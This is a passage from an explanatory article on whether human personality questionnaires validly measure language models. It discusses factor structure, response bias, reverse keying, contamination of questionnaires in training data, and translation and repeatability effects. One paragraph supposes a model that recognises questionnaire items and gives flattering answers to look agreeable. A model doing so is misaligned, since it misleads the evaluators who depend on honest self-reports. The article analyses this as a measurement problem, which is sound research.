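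Researchers then had people rate themselves or others on such variables and applied factor analysis to the ratings. Suppose many people each rate an acquaintance on four adjectives: talkative, outgoing, tidy and punctual. Talkative people tend to be outgoing and tidy people tend to be punctual, but the two pairs are unrelated. Factor analysis can explain these correlations with two unobserved dimensions, called factors. An adjective's *loading* is its correlation with a factor. If two adjectives share one factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. If talkative and outgoing have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If tidy and punctual have loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 on the second, they correlate at 0.54.

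The calculation does not name the factors. A researcher reads the adjectives and decides to call the first one extraversion and the second conscientiousness.

Cattell thought there were at least a dozen personality factors, but other researchers who analysed the same variables could replicate only five. In 1961 Tupes and Christal compared eight samples for the US Air Force and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, recounts how John Digman, who had favoured ten factors, collected old correlation tables for a class in 1978. Digman found clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables. When he extracted six or more factors from the tables he had collected, the results of different studies did not match, but with five they matched closely.

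The choice of variables affected what researchers called the fifth factor. Cattell replaced all his variables about intellect with an intelligence test, then left the test out of later studies. This left little about intellect in the list, and Tupes and Christal named the fifth factor Culture. When researchers put the missing words about intellect back, the factor looked more like Intellect. Others call it Openness to Experience, and Goldberg described the disagreement as "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment".

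### What psychologists still dispute

The psychologist Jack Block objected that many confirmations of the Big Five had inherited Cattell's selection of variables. There was already a partial answer. In 1990 Goldberg had collected self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors, which hardly changed when he extracted more. His 1995 reply to Block had the title *So what do you propose we use instead?*

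Studies in other languages have produced less uniform results. John and colleagues report that Dutch studies also found five factors, but the fifth was more about unconventionality and rebelliousness than imagination. Saucier and Goldberg, in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, compared English with 12 other languages and concluded that the Big Five reappears more clearly in some than in others. The HEXACO model came out of this work. In 2004 its proponents reported six factors in adjective studies from seven languages. HEXACO adds Honesty-Humility to the Big Five and changes which traits fall under agreeableness and neuroticism.

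An evaluator using the five dimensions of the Big Five might rate the polite replies of the hypothetical Model A as agreeable. HEXACO has a sixth dimension, Honesty-Humility, and the praise in those replies could lower the model's score on it.

Psychologists also disagree about what a factor is. The usual statistical model treats it as a common cause of the answers:

answer = loading × trait + everything else that affects the answer

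On this view, extraversion makes people talkative and outgoing. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, calls factors "convenient fictions" for organising correlations. He factor-analysed 19 body measurements from the US Air Force and found a general factor, best described as physical size. Size summarises arm length, chest diameter and the other measurements rather than causing them, and Revelle argues that personality traits may be summaries in the same sense. Network theorists also suggest that behaviours may influence each other directly. Someone who talks to strangers gets invited to more parties and meets more strangers there, so talkativeness and sociability rise together without a common cause.

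Some correlations may also come from the wording. In *Beyond the lexical personality traits*, the blogger tailcalled points out that questionnaires contain near-synonyms such as "I am sensitive to the needs of others" and "I am concerned about others". Anyone who answers consistently will rate these similarly, so a factor may reflect a cluster of synonyms. This concern is greater for language models because they learn from text which words have similar meanings.

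### What has to stay the same when the respondent changes

Suppose the four adjectives go to a second group, whose members differ mainly in how strongly they present themselves in a good light. All four adjectives are complimentary, so one factor now affects every answer. Keep the loadings at 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, but put them all on that one factor:

| Pair of adjectives | First group (two factors) | Second group (one factor) |
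|---|---|---|
| Talkative and outgoing | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Tidy and punctual | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Talkative and tidy | 0 | 0.72 |
| Talkative and punctual | 0 | 0.48 |
| Outgoing and tidy | 0 | 0.63 |
| Outgoing and punctual | 0 | 0.42 |

The correlations within each pair are identical in the two groups, so the extraversion and conscientiousness scales are each equally reliable in both groups. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency among items, is 0.72 for one scale and 0.70 for the other. Only the correlations between the scales show that they measure the same thing in the second group.

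The technical name for what the second group lacks is *measurement invariance*. A test has it if people with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. For a single item, we can write

expected answer = a + λξ

where ξ is the level of the trait, λ is the loading and *a* is the answer of someone with an average level. Suppose that for people an item has a = 3 and λ = 0.8 on a five-point scale. A person who answers 4.2 on average is then 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, because 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.2. If training has made a model agree with such items by default, its values might be a = 4.2 and λ = 0.1. It would also answer 4.2, but with a perfectly average level of the trait. Scoring it by the human values would turn a habit of answering into an unusual personality.

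### The evidence that human questionnaires work on models

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case that human personality dimensions transfer to language models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The team gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression and creativity.

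Correlations can only be calculated if answers vary, so the team had each model answer as different characters. One prompt described someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, then asked how accurately the statement "I value cooperation over competition" described that person. The team combined 50 such biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each model.

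The results depended heavily on training. *Base* models have learned only to continue text, while *instruction-tuned* models have also been trained to follow instructions. For GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, alpha was 0.95 or higher on all five scales of the long questionnaire. For a base version of Google's PaLM, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. GPT-4o's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average for the same trait, while those of the base Llama 2 models hardly correlated. A good test should also distinguish between traits. In GPT-4o, the correlation between two measures of the same trait exceeded the correlations between different traits by 0.48 on average, above the team's threshold of 0.40. Several smaller models did not reach that threshold.

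Serapio-García and colleagues could also change the scores with prompts that described a character using trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level correlated with the resulting score at 0.80 or more. The prompts also affected the social media posts that the more capable models wrote.

This is good evidence that a large instruction-tuned model can keep up a character across hundreds of questions. The team put each item in a separate prompt, so the model could not copy its earlier answers. But a model that understands the items will answer near-synonyms alike, and the two questionnaires cover much the same things. The shaping test has a similar weakness, since a model told to be extremely talkative will agree that it is talkative. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suspect that language understanding and instruction following explain much of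 the pattern.

Their tests of criterion validity have a related limitation, because the criteria were further questionnaires answered by the same simulated respondents. More agreeable respondents reported less aggression and more open ones reported more creativity, as people do. But a model that can reproduce how agreeable people describe themselves could pass these tests without behaving agreeably towards a user.

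Serapio-García and colleagues did not rely on factor analysis, the conventional method, to check the five dimensions. They judged it unsuitable for three reasons. First, they were using existing tests, whose structure came from human data, rather than building new ones. Second, they reused the same biographies with different instructions, so the simulated respondents varied less randomly than separate individuals would. Third, they scored each trait as a plain average of its items, which they thought made a check of the factors unnecessary as long as the other evidence was good.

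The second reason also applies to the alphas and the correlations between questionnaires, because they came from the same 1,250 respondents, who shared only 50 biographies. The third reason is hard to accept for a claim about dimensions, since the two groups in the invented example had equally reliable scales but different structures. The team's correlations between different traits are a better defence, because they would have shown whether any traits had merged completely.

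The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution" on the 13 models whose data allowed it. In GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, over 72% of the 300 items loaded on the factor that human data would predict, so these models reproduced much of the human structure. In Mixtral and the smallest Llama 2 chat model, fewer than 45% of the items loaded on the predicted factor.

### Failed factor structure

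Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 100 short character descriptions for each model. In human data, the items form five distinct groups, one for each trait. None of the three models' answers showed this grouping, whether each question came in a new conversation or all of them came in one. The models also tended to agree with both an item and its opposite, which made the grouping even less clear.

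They then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance and measures how well they reproduce the correlations. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect fit, and Sühr and colleagues required at least 0.95. When all the questions came in one conversation, the results were:

| | All five factors together | One factor per trait, averaged over the traits |
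|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.79 |

People also failed to meet the cut-off, so failing it cannot by itself show that a test is wrong for models. On the simpler test of whether each trait's items share a factor, GPT-4 did about as well as people. The human figure of 0.71 comes from a different questionnaire, so it is only a rough comparison.

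When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, the human fit rose to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell to 0.55. Earlier work had brought the human fit to acceptable or nearly acceptable levels by adding a factor for the tendency to agree, but this method produced no solution for any of the models. The sample of 100 characters is small for 60 items, which may explain some of these problems.

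Llama 2 had an alpha of 0.94, higher than the human 0.87, but the worst fit in the table. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha has no useful interpretation when the factor model behind it fails. This does not refute the earlier results for PaLM and GPT-4o. Sühr and colleagues allow that the disagreement could be due to the different models or to the earlier questionnaire, which was five times as long.

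### Four dimensions that merged

Both studies tested a few models in many roles. *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, July 2026) instead compared 244 models from 49 families. The team first assessed the content validity of five candidate questionnaires. Items written for people did not reach an adequate level, but items adapted for models could. The team then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models, so nonsensical questions about parties and belongings do not easily explain the results.

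Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a model typically differs from the average by about 0.17, the square root of 0.03. One Big Five score is therefore weak evidence of which model produced it. Averaging many answers might still reveal a stable order of models, provided that the other 97% is mostly noise that cancels out, but the differences between models ranked by agreeableness, for example, would be small.

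Four of the five dimensions also merged, with correlations of at least 0.92. Some overlap is normal. *Stability and Plasticity*, from the University of Minnesota, describes work by Colin DeYoung and colleagues, who found that the five human traits cluster into two broader ones and that bias in the ratings does not account for this. But the overlap in humans is much smaller. In a sample of 158,631 people that Revelle presents, the strongest correlation between any two of the five traits was 0.32 after correction for unreliability. Two scores correlated at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so giving them separate labels comes close to the jangle fallacy.

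The pattern resembles the second group in the invented example. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that training had shifted the scores towards socially desirable traits. If companies differ mainly in how far they push models in that direction, models that sound kinder will also sound more organised and calmer. The 244 models are not independent, since models in the same family share much of their training, and this could exaggerate the overlap. Even so, a model's ratings for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability may amount to a single finding.

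### One model in many roles, or many models

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. A language model told to play 1,250 characters will make the shy ones quiet and the careless ones untidy. Factor analysis of its answers might recover all five human dimensions, and it would show how the model associates human traits. A researcher who wanted to learn how models differ from each other would need to test many models without assigned characters.

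Serapio-García and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the character, so their correlations show which answers change together when a description changes. Zierahn and colleagues compared different models, so their correlations reflect differences in training instead. GPT-4o can therefore keep the five traits reasonably distinct across its characters while four of them merge across models.

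A single model without an assigned character may have no structure to find. When Sühr and colleagues tested this, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even when they made the model's choice of words more random.

The choice of characters matters as well. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-4 either generic or demographic descriptions of people. The generic ones had a few random sentences about someone's tastes and life, while the demographic ones listed facts such as the age, occupation and income of real participants in a British survey. With generic descriptions, all 13 scales reached an alpha of 0.70. With demographic ones, only four did, and the factor analysis of the Big Five items could not be completed. Petrov and colleagues used the same model and items both times, so the personality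 test could appear fairly reliable or unreliable depending on which descriptions they used.

Richer character descriptions seem to help models simulate people. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025), which also checked structural validity, reports that characters built from interviews about personality produced more human-like variation. That would be useful to someone who wants simulated survey participants, but it does not make the Big Five a better description of the model that plays them.

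### Is it a category mistake to give a model a personality test?

Some critics think the problem is more basic than poor fit. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as evidence of a human-like trait. They compare the score to the number a heart rate monitor might show if strapped to a robot arm, which has no pulse.

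They support this by describing how psychologists build a test. Psychologists start with a theory of human behaviour, write items for a particular population, try them on a sample of that population and keep the items with suitable loadings. One such questionnaire is for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, a population that includes no models. Eleven-year-olds would also get scores on an undergraduate mathematics exam, but those scores might reflect who managed to look up the answers on a phone more than mathematical ability.

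Sühr and colleagues also warn that a human-looking average score is weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality. On the questionnaire they discuss, human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, and choosing answers at random gives an average of 3.

The exam and the random answers are good reasons to demand new evidence before using a test on models. The robot arm comparison suggests that there is nothing to measure, which is a stronger claim and harder to establish. We know a robot arm has no pulse because we know a pulse comes from a heart. Researchers don't agree on what produces a personality trait, or even on whether a trait is a cause. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and they accept recalibrating existing tests as one way forward. Researchers can only check whether the model of human personality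 explains language models' answers as well as it explains people's. The dispute therefore depends on the evidence about structure and prediction.

In March 2026, four months before their study of 244 models, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues listed six features that define personality traits in psychology and reviewed the research on each. Their paper, *LLMs Aren’t Human*, concludes that language models don't fully have any of the six features.

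| Defining feature | What the research on models showed |
|---|---|
| Internal factors lie behind the trait | Mixed: answers are consistent in some studies but change with the test format in others |
| The trait is stable over time | Too little evidence to decide |
| It is consistent across situations | Weak: scores change with the prompt, the assigned character and the conversation partner |
| It captures differences between individuals | Limited: most models have a similar, socially desirable profile |
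| It influences and predicts behaviour | Mixed |
| It is an apt description | Poor: many items make no sense for a model |

"Fully" sets a high standard, and the rows are not equally strong. There is too little evidence to say whether the traits are stable over time. A model that answers as an introvert because the prompt told it to is following an instruction, as a human actor would. Changes after a trivial rewording are more damaging to the case for consistency, because no one asked for them. Human traits faced a similar objection in the 1960s, and Goldberg's history opens with a joke about it: "Once upon a time, we had no personalities". Critics argued that behaviour depends too much on the situation for traits to exist.

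The 3% figure from the team's later study strengthened the case on individual differences. The same study weakened the case on apt description, because adapted items could reach adequate content validity. The list works better as separate tests than as a definition that models either satisfy or fail.

### If a trait is only a summary

Someone who accepts all this evidence can still defend trait words for models by following Revelle's account of human traits. On that account, agreeableness in people may be a summary of behaviour, like size. A model would then not need feelings or a human-like inner cause to be agreeable, as long as it behaved in the ways the word summarises.

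This reply disposes of the first row in the table of defining features. It also weakens the objection from factor structure, since a useful summary does not need a single factor behind it. Revelle gives an example with ten questionnaire items about masculine and feminine activities, five of each. The two sets correlate with each other at only 0.06. One set correlates with the respondent's gender at 0.56 and the other at 0.52, but all ten items together reach 0.74. Only about 15% of the variance in the combined score comes from a common factor, so a psychologist who cared only about clean structure would have rejected the better predictor.

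The defence still needs some evidence. Air Force researchers measured arms and chests, whereas a questionnaire records a model's statements about itself. Even if those statements are perfectly consistent, summarising them does not summarise the model's conduct. An evaluator who wants to call a model agreeable in this sense needs records of what it does with users, or proof that its answers predict those records. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says one purpose of the team's method is to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour.

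The evaluator also has to justify grouping traits in this particular way, because the best grouping depends on the purpose. Agreeableness, for example, combines concern for others with compliance, but a developer who wants a kind model that sticks to correct answers needs to measure them separately. The evaluator would have to show that Big Five labels predict such behaviour better than HEXACO labels do, or than factors drawn from models' own answers.

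Trait scores would also have to explain a model's behaviour better than a single score for socially desirable answers does. When two traits correlate at 0.92, only about 15% of the variance in each is not shared with the other. If a model's agreeableness score explains why it abandons the answer 408, and its conscientiousness score explains something else, the difference has to come from that 15%.

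## How the choice of questionnaire items changes a model's profile

A trait score is the average of the answers to a particular set of questionnaire items, and other items about the same trait can give a different average. The difference is usually small in people, but in language models it can turn a high score into a low one, because many models favour one end of the answer scale whatever the item is about. Psychologists call this a *response bias*.

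### Separating the trait from the bias

Many personality questionnaires mix *forward-keyed* items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with *reverse-keyed* items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both.

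Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, built a measurement model on this contrast. It treats each answer as a sum:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait and *b* is the response bias. The key *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

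forward mean = θ + b
reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)
b = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − m

For example, a model might answer agreeableness items on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint m is 3, with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8. The trait estimate is 3 + ½(0.4) = 3.2, and the bias estimate is ½(8.0) − 3 = 1.0. The model is barely above the midpoint in agreeableness but has a strong tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

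Evaluators normally flip the reverse answers before averaging, so 3.8 becomes 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. The forward items alone therefore give this model a score of 4.2, and the reverse items alone give it 2.2. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, and both kinds count equally, the expected score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias drops out only when exactly half the items are reversed. With any other mix, the choice of items can change which of two models ranks higher. Call the model above E, and compare it with an invented Model F that has more of the trait but leans towards disagreeing:

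| Share of reverse-keyed items | Model E (trait 3.2, bias +1.0) | Model F (trait 3.6, bias −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.20 | 3.10 |
| 25% | 3.70 | 3.35 |
| 50% | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| 100% | 2.20 | 4.10 |

E ranks as the more agreeable model on any questionnaire with fewer than about 37% reverse-keyed items.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked each item in a new conversation. They gave the models no characters to play, so each model counted as one respondent.

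The test is to correlate the forward means with the unflipped reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together and it is positive. When there are enough items for noise to be negligible, a correlation of ρ gives

share of differences due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

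For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which implies that bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. Five models had each answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations still imply a share of about 78% to 87% for models.

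These percentages describe differences between models. They would not reveal a trait level that all the models shared.

A general habit of agreeing, learned from training that rewards agreement with users, would not explain why some of these models leaned towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

The result is weaker for the best-known commercial models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and only ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The correlations were still positive among those ten, but smaller. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Ten models are too few for a reliable estimate, so the 81% to 90% range may not hold for leading commercial models.

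Meyer and colleagues also compared the proprietary models with the average person and found the models consistently more biased. Across personality and risk scales, bias averaged 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person. This comparison favours people, because in an average over thousands of them, those who lean towards "agree" offset those who lean the other way.

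### Why biased answers look consistent

In the trait-and-bias model, bias alone can produce a high Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often take as a sign that a questionnaire measures a coherent trait. Two items keyed the same way share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is the trait variance plus the bias variance. For two items keyed in opposite directions, the covariance is the trait variance minus the bias variance, after the evaluator reverse-scores one of them.

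The table below works this out for a ten-item scale and two invented groups, with a noise variance of 1 for each item.

| | Alpha, ten forward items | Alpha, five forward and five reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trait (trait variance 0.8, bias variance 0.2) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Mostly bias (trait variance 0.2, bias variance 0.8) | 0.91 | 0.37 |

On the all-forward scale the two groups look equally consistent. Only the balanced scale tells them apart.

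The real data follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking to the five personality scales, for a total of 29 instruments. The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation among its items tended to be, with a correlation of −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. In the models, instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. Consistency fell to about zero on balanced instruments, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The pattern in models held across ten ways of presenting the items, including one that reversed the order of the answer options.

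Tasks that ask for a choice have the same weakness. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B appears to prefer risk. Moving the risky lottery to option A in half the problems corrects this. In one of the tasks, however, the position of the risky option depended on whether the lottery involved gains or losses. A respondent who is cautious about gains and bold about losses, as many people are, would appear to favour one position on that task even without a position bias.

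Meyer and colleagues call for re-examining earlier reliability results, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presented the Serapio-García method as the first scientifically validated one for chatbots. Response bias does not explain the Serapio-García study's main result well, because close to half the items for each trait in its long questionnaire were reverse-keyed, and a strong bias lowers alpha on such a questionnaire. GPT-4o's high alphas probably come from the characters it had to play, since it kept an outgoing character outgoing on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that relied on mostly forward-keyed questionnaires and tested models without assigning them characters.

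### Questionnaires in the training data

Popular questionnaires and their scoring instructions are easy to find online, so models have probably learned from both. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in 21 models. They used four questionnaires, on the Big Five, values, moral judgement and the Dark Triad.

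When the researchers blanked out the most informative word of an item, the models supplied it 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time. When asked which dimension an item measured, the models averaged 0.95 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The researchers then told the models to aim for a particular score on each item. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.11 points on average, and the least successful model missed it by 1.23.

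Filling in missing words is the best evidence of memorisation, because a sentence like "I see myself as someone who is …" could end in hundreds of ways. Naming the dimension an item measures is much easier, since anyone who understands the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion. Most models could not recite whole items word for word, partly because some refused on copyright grounds. The target-score test shows that models can produce a chosen profile on request, but not that they aim for one without being asked.

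Balanced keying would not expose a model that aimed for a flattering profile. A model that recognises agreeableness items and gives the attractive answer will agree with the forward items and disagree with the reverse ones. An agreeable respondent would do the same, so the flattering answers would raise the half-difference as if they reflected the trait.

### Questions closer to ordinary use

Evaluators can make a model less likely to recognise a questionnaire by using items that resemble real conversations. *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song et al., 2025) compares standard questionnaires with Value Portrait, a set of 520 replies to real requests for help or advice. In one item, somebody whose fiancé's father is seriously ill asks what to do if the father dies close to the wedding. The reply recommends cancelling the wedding for now, out of respect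 for the family. The model rates how closely the reply matches its own thoughts, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

Ten models took both kinds of test. The researchers ranked each model's five traits by score on each test and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation between a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and Value Portrait ranged from −0.20 for Llama 3.1 405B to 0.90 for GPT-4o mini, with an average of 0.26. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only five traits, but the low average means that a model's strongest trait on one test is often not its strongest on the other.

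The gap was larger when the models played a role. When told to answer as a man and then as a woman, they gave trait scores that differed by an average of 1.91 points on the 44-item questionnaire's five-point scale. The difference was 0.23 points on Value Portrait and 0.05 among real men and women. An evaluator who used only the standard questionnaire would conclude that the models hold extreme gender stereotypes. The realistic items suggest a much milder effect on how they respond to requests for advice.

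Value Portrait also has weaknesses as a standard. The wedding reply counts towards conscientiousness because, in a sample of 46 people, those who identified with it also tended to score higher on a short conscientiousness test. Testing 520 replies against five traits gives 2,600 such correlations, and about 55 of them would pass the threshold of 0.3 by chance. Only 227 replies received a trait label, so a fair number of the labels may be accidental. A link found in people also may not exist in models.

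A reply received a trait label only if identifying with it was associated with more of that trait. Every item on the trait scales is therefore forward-keyed, which is the design most exposed to response bias. Choi and colleagues had to drop two smaller Llama models because they answered "somewhat like me" to every item.

The keying may also explain an odd result with famous characters. On the standard questionnaires, models playing heroes such as Harry Potter scored higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than models playing villains, as expected. On Value Portrait, the heroes scored higher on every trait, including neuroticism. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models can't carry a character over into realistic situations. But much of the advice in Value Portrait is presumably sensible, and a model playing Voldemort convincingly would reject it, whichever trait the item measures.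 Because agreeing with any item raises the score for its trait, these rejections would lower every score.

The study's shortest standard questionnaire fits the trait-and-bias model well. It has ten items, two per trait, one keyed in each direction. After reverse-scoring, the two items correlated at −0.23 for extraversion and −0.37 for neuroticism, as they would if bias outweighed the trait. Across the same ten models, the correlation for agreeableness was 0.54, so bias did not outweigh every trait.

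### The language of the test

Translating a questionnaire also changes its items. *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an October 2026 article in PCWPlus, describes a study from China's University of Science and Technology, published in *Royal Society Open Science*. The researchers gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also tested Le Chat in French. They ran each test 30 times. Several models answered differently when only the language changed.

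Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found the same with newer models and a wider range of tests. They gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, moral views and social attitudes, five times in each language. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on extraversion and respect for authority, and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and fairness, with GPT-5.4 changing least. A stronger tendency to agree in one language would not easily explain shifts in both directions.

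The language also affected which items the models answered. After repeated attempts, 17.2% of the English items and 9.5% of the Chinese ones still had no valid answer, because the model refused, called the item inapplicable or replied in a form that the researchers could not score. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 44.9% unanswered in English and 30.7% in Chinese. Models skipped about a quarter of the extraversion items on the Big Five questionnaire, but very few of the items about dominance or cruelty. When a model answers only some of the items for a trait, its score in effect comes from a shorter questionnaire whose items differ between languages.

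Part of the language effect may come from the translation, because a sentence and its translation rarely have exactly the same connotations. To rule this out, evaluators would have to test the two versions of the questionnaire for measurement invariance, using responses from the models themselves.

### Profiles that repeat from run to run

Still, there is good evidence that a model's answers to a given questionnaire are repeatable. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a 2026 review, describes reproducible, model-specific answers as the most robust finding in its field. Repeatability depends on the model, though. In research from the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, summarised in Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave fairly consistent results over time, while GPT-4 and Gemini varied more.

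In the study by Shao and colleagues, a model's five runs resembled each other far more than they resembled other models' runs. The pattern of answers and gaps was distinctive enough to identify the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version clearly differed from each other.

The nine models also had much in common. Most scored high on concern for fairness and for others, and low on dominance, on excuses for immoral conduct and on enjoyment of cruelty. If agreement counts towards both fairness and cruelty, a uniform lean towards "agree" would have raised both scores, but only fairness was high, so the content of the items must have influenced the answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to training and do not treat it as evidence of a human-like personality. They describe the profiles as signatures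 of how each model responds under particular conditions.

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of testing to clinical scales. They gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, five of them checklists for anxiety, depression and other symptoms. They repeated each test at several settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Personality scores hardly moved, while anxiety and depression scores varied most. Fedorinina and colleagues compare this with people, whose symptoms change more than their personalities do.

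The comparison depends partly on how Fedorinina and colleagues measure variation. They divide the standard deviation by the mean. Suppose a model scores 0, 0 and 3 out of 100 on a depression scale in three runs. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the variation is about 170%. Scores of 68, 71 and 74 on a personality scale give about 4%, although those scores are further apart. Some of the largest variation values in the study came from scales with very low averages. The researchers advise caution with those values but still regard them as real relative variability.

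The clinical scores are also hard to interpret. GigaChat, a Russian model, had the highest depression scores, and GPT-6-Luna's answers indicated no symptoms. Models that scored high on one anxiety scale tended to score high on others (correlations of 0.44 to 0.76). The scales may measure one thing, but nearly every endorsement on a symptom checklist counts towards the disorder, so a model that tends to endorse items would also score high on several checklists. The depression scales were less strongly correlated, only one pair significantly so. Fedorinina and colleagues say that words such as "depression" apply to the models only metaphorically.

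Fifteen people also filled in the questionnaires and then had the chatbot they normally use do the same. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's scores and their chatbot's was between 0.44 and 0.88. This might be because chatbots adapt to their users, or only because some scales produce low scores in almost all people and chatbots. Comparing each person's scores with those of somebody else's chatbot would help to decide between these explanations.

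The two studies of repeatable profiles disagree about neuroticism. Shao and colleagues found comparatively high emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, in most of their models, while Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all of theirs. The studies used different questionnaires, languages and prompts, and mostly different models, so either result could be accurate for its own conditions. However, a reader who saw only one study would get a confident and repeatable answer about whether chatbots are anxious, which the other study would contradict.

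### How a repeatable score can miss the trait

Repeating a test shows whether a model's answers recur, but those answers include its bias. Model E will score 4.2 on the forward items both today and next month, although its trait level is 3.2. Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases are stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire. Identifying a model from its answers has the same limitation, because a stable bias distinguishes a model as well as a stable trait does. Shao and colleagues report that models differ on 19 of 20 dimensions. Their comparison shows that the differences exceed the variation between runs, but not whether they come from the attributes that the dimensions are named after.

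In an explanation collected by Fedorinina and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini said it had no real self on which to base preferences and was not allowed to lie, so it had always answered "1". Such explanations may not reflect how a model produced its answers, but this strategy would be perfectly repeatable. On a symptom checklist where 1 means "not at all", it would indicate excellent mental health. On a five-point personality scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse-scored items, the forward items would score 1 and the reverse-scored items 5, so every trait would average exactly 3. On an agreeableness scale with only forward items, the same answers would make the model appear extremely disagreeable.

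Repeating the same test would not reveal the problem, but changing the items would. An evaluator can score the forward and reverse items separately and check whether the models rank in the same order on both. Where a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, so that 5 means "disagree" on those. Nobody has yet tested whether that works. Reversing the scale for every item does not help, because a tendency to choose one end of the scale still affects all the answers in the same way.

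## Whether trait scores predict what a model does

A model can give the same answers every time on a well-balanced questionnaire and still not act in line with them. Criterion validity concerns whether the answers predict the model's behaviour.

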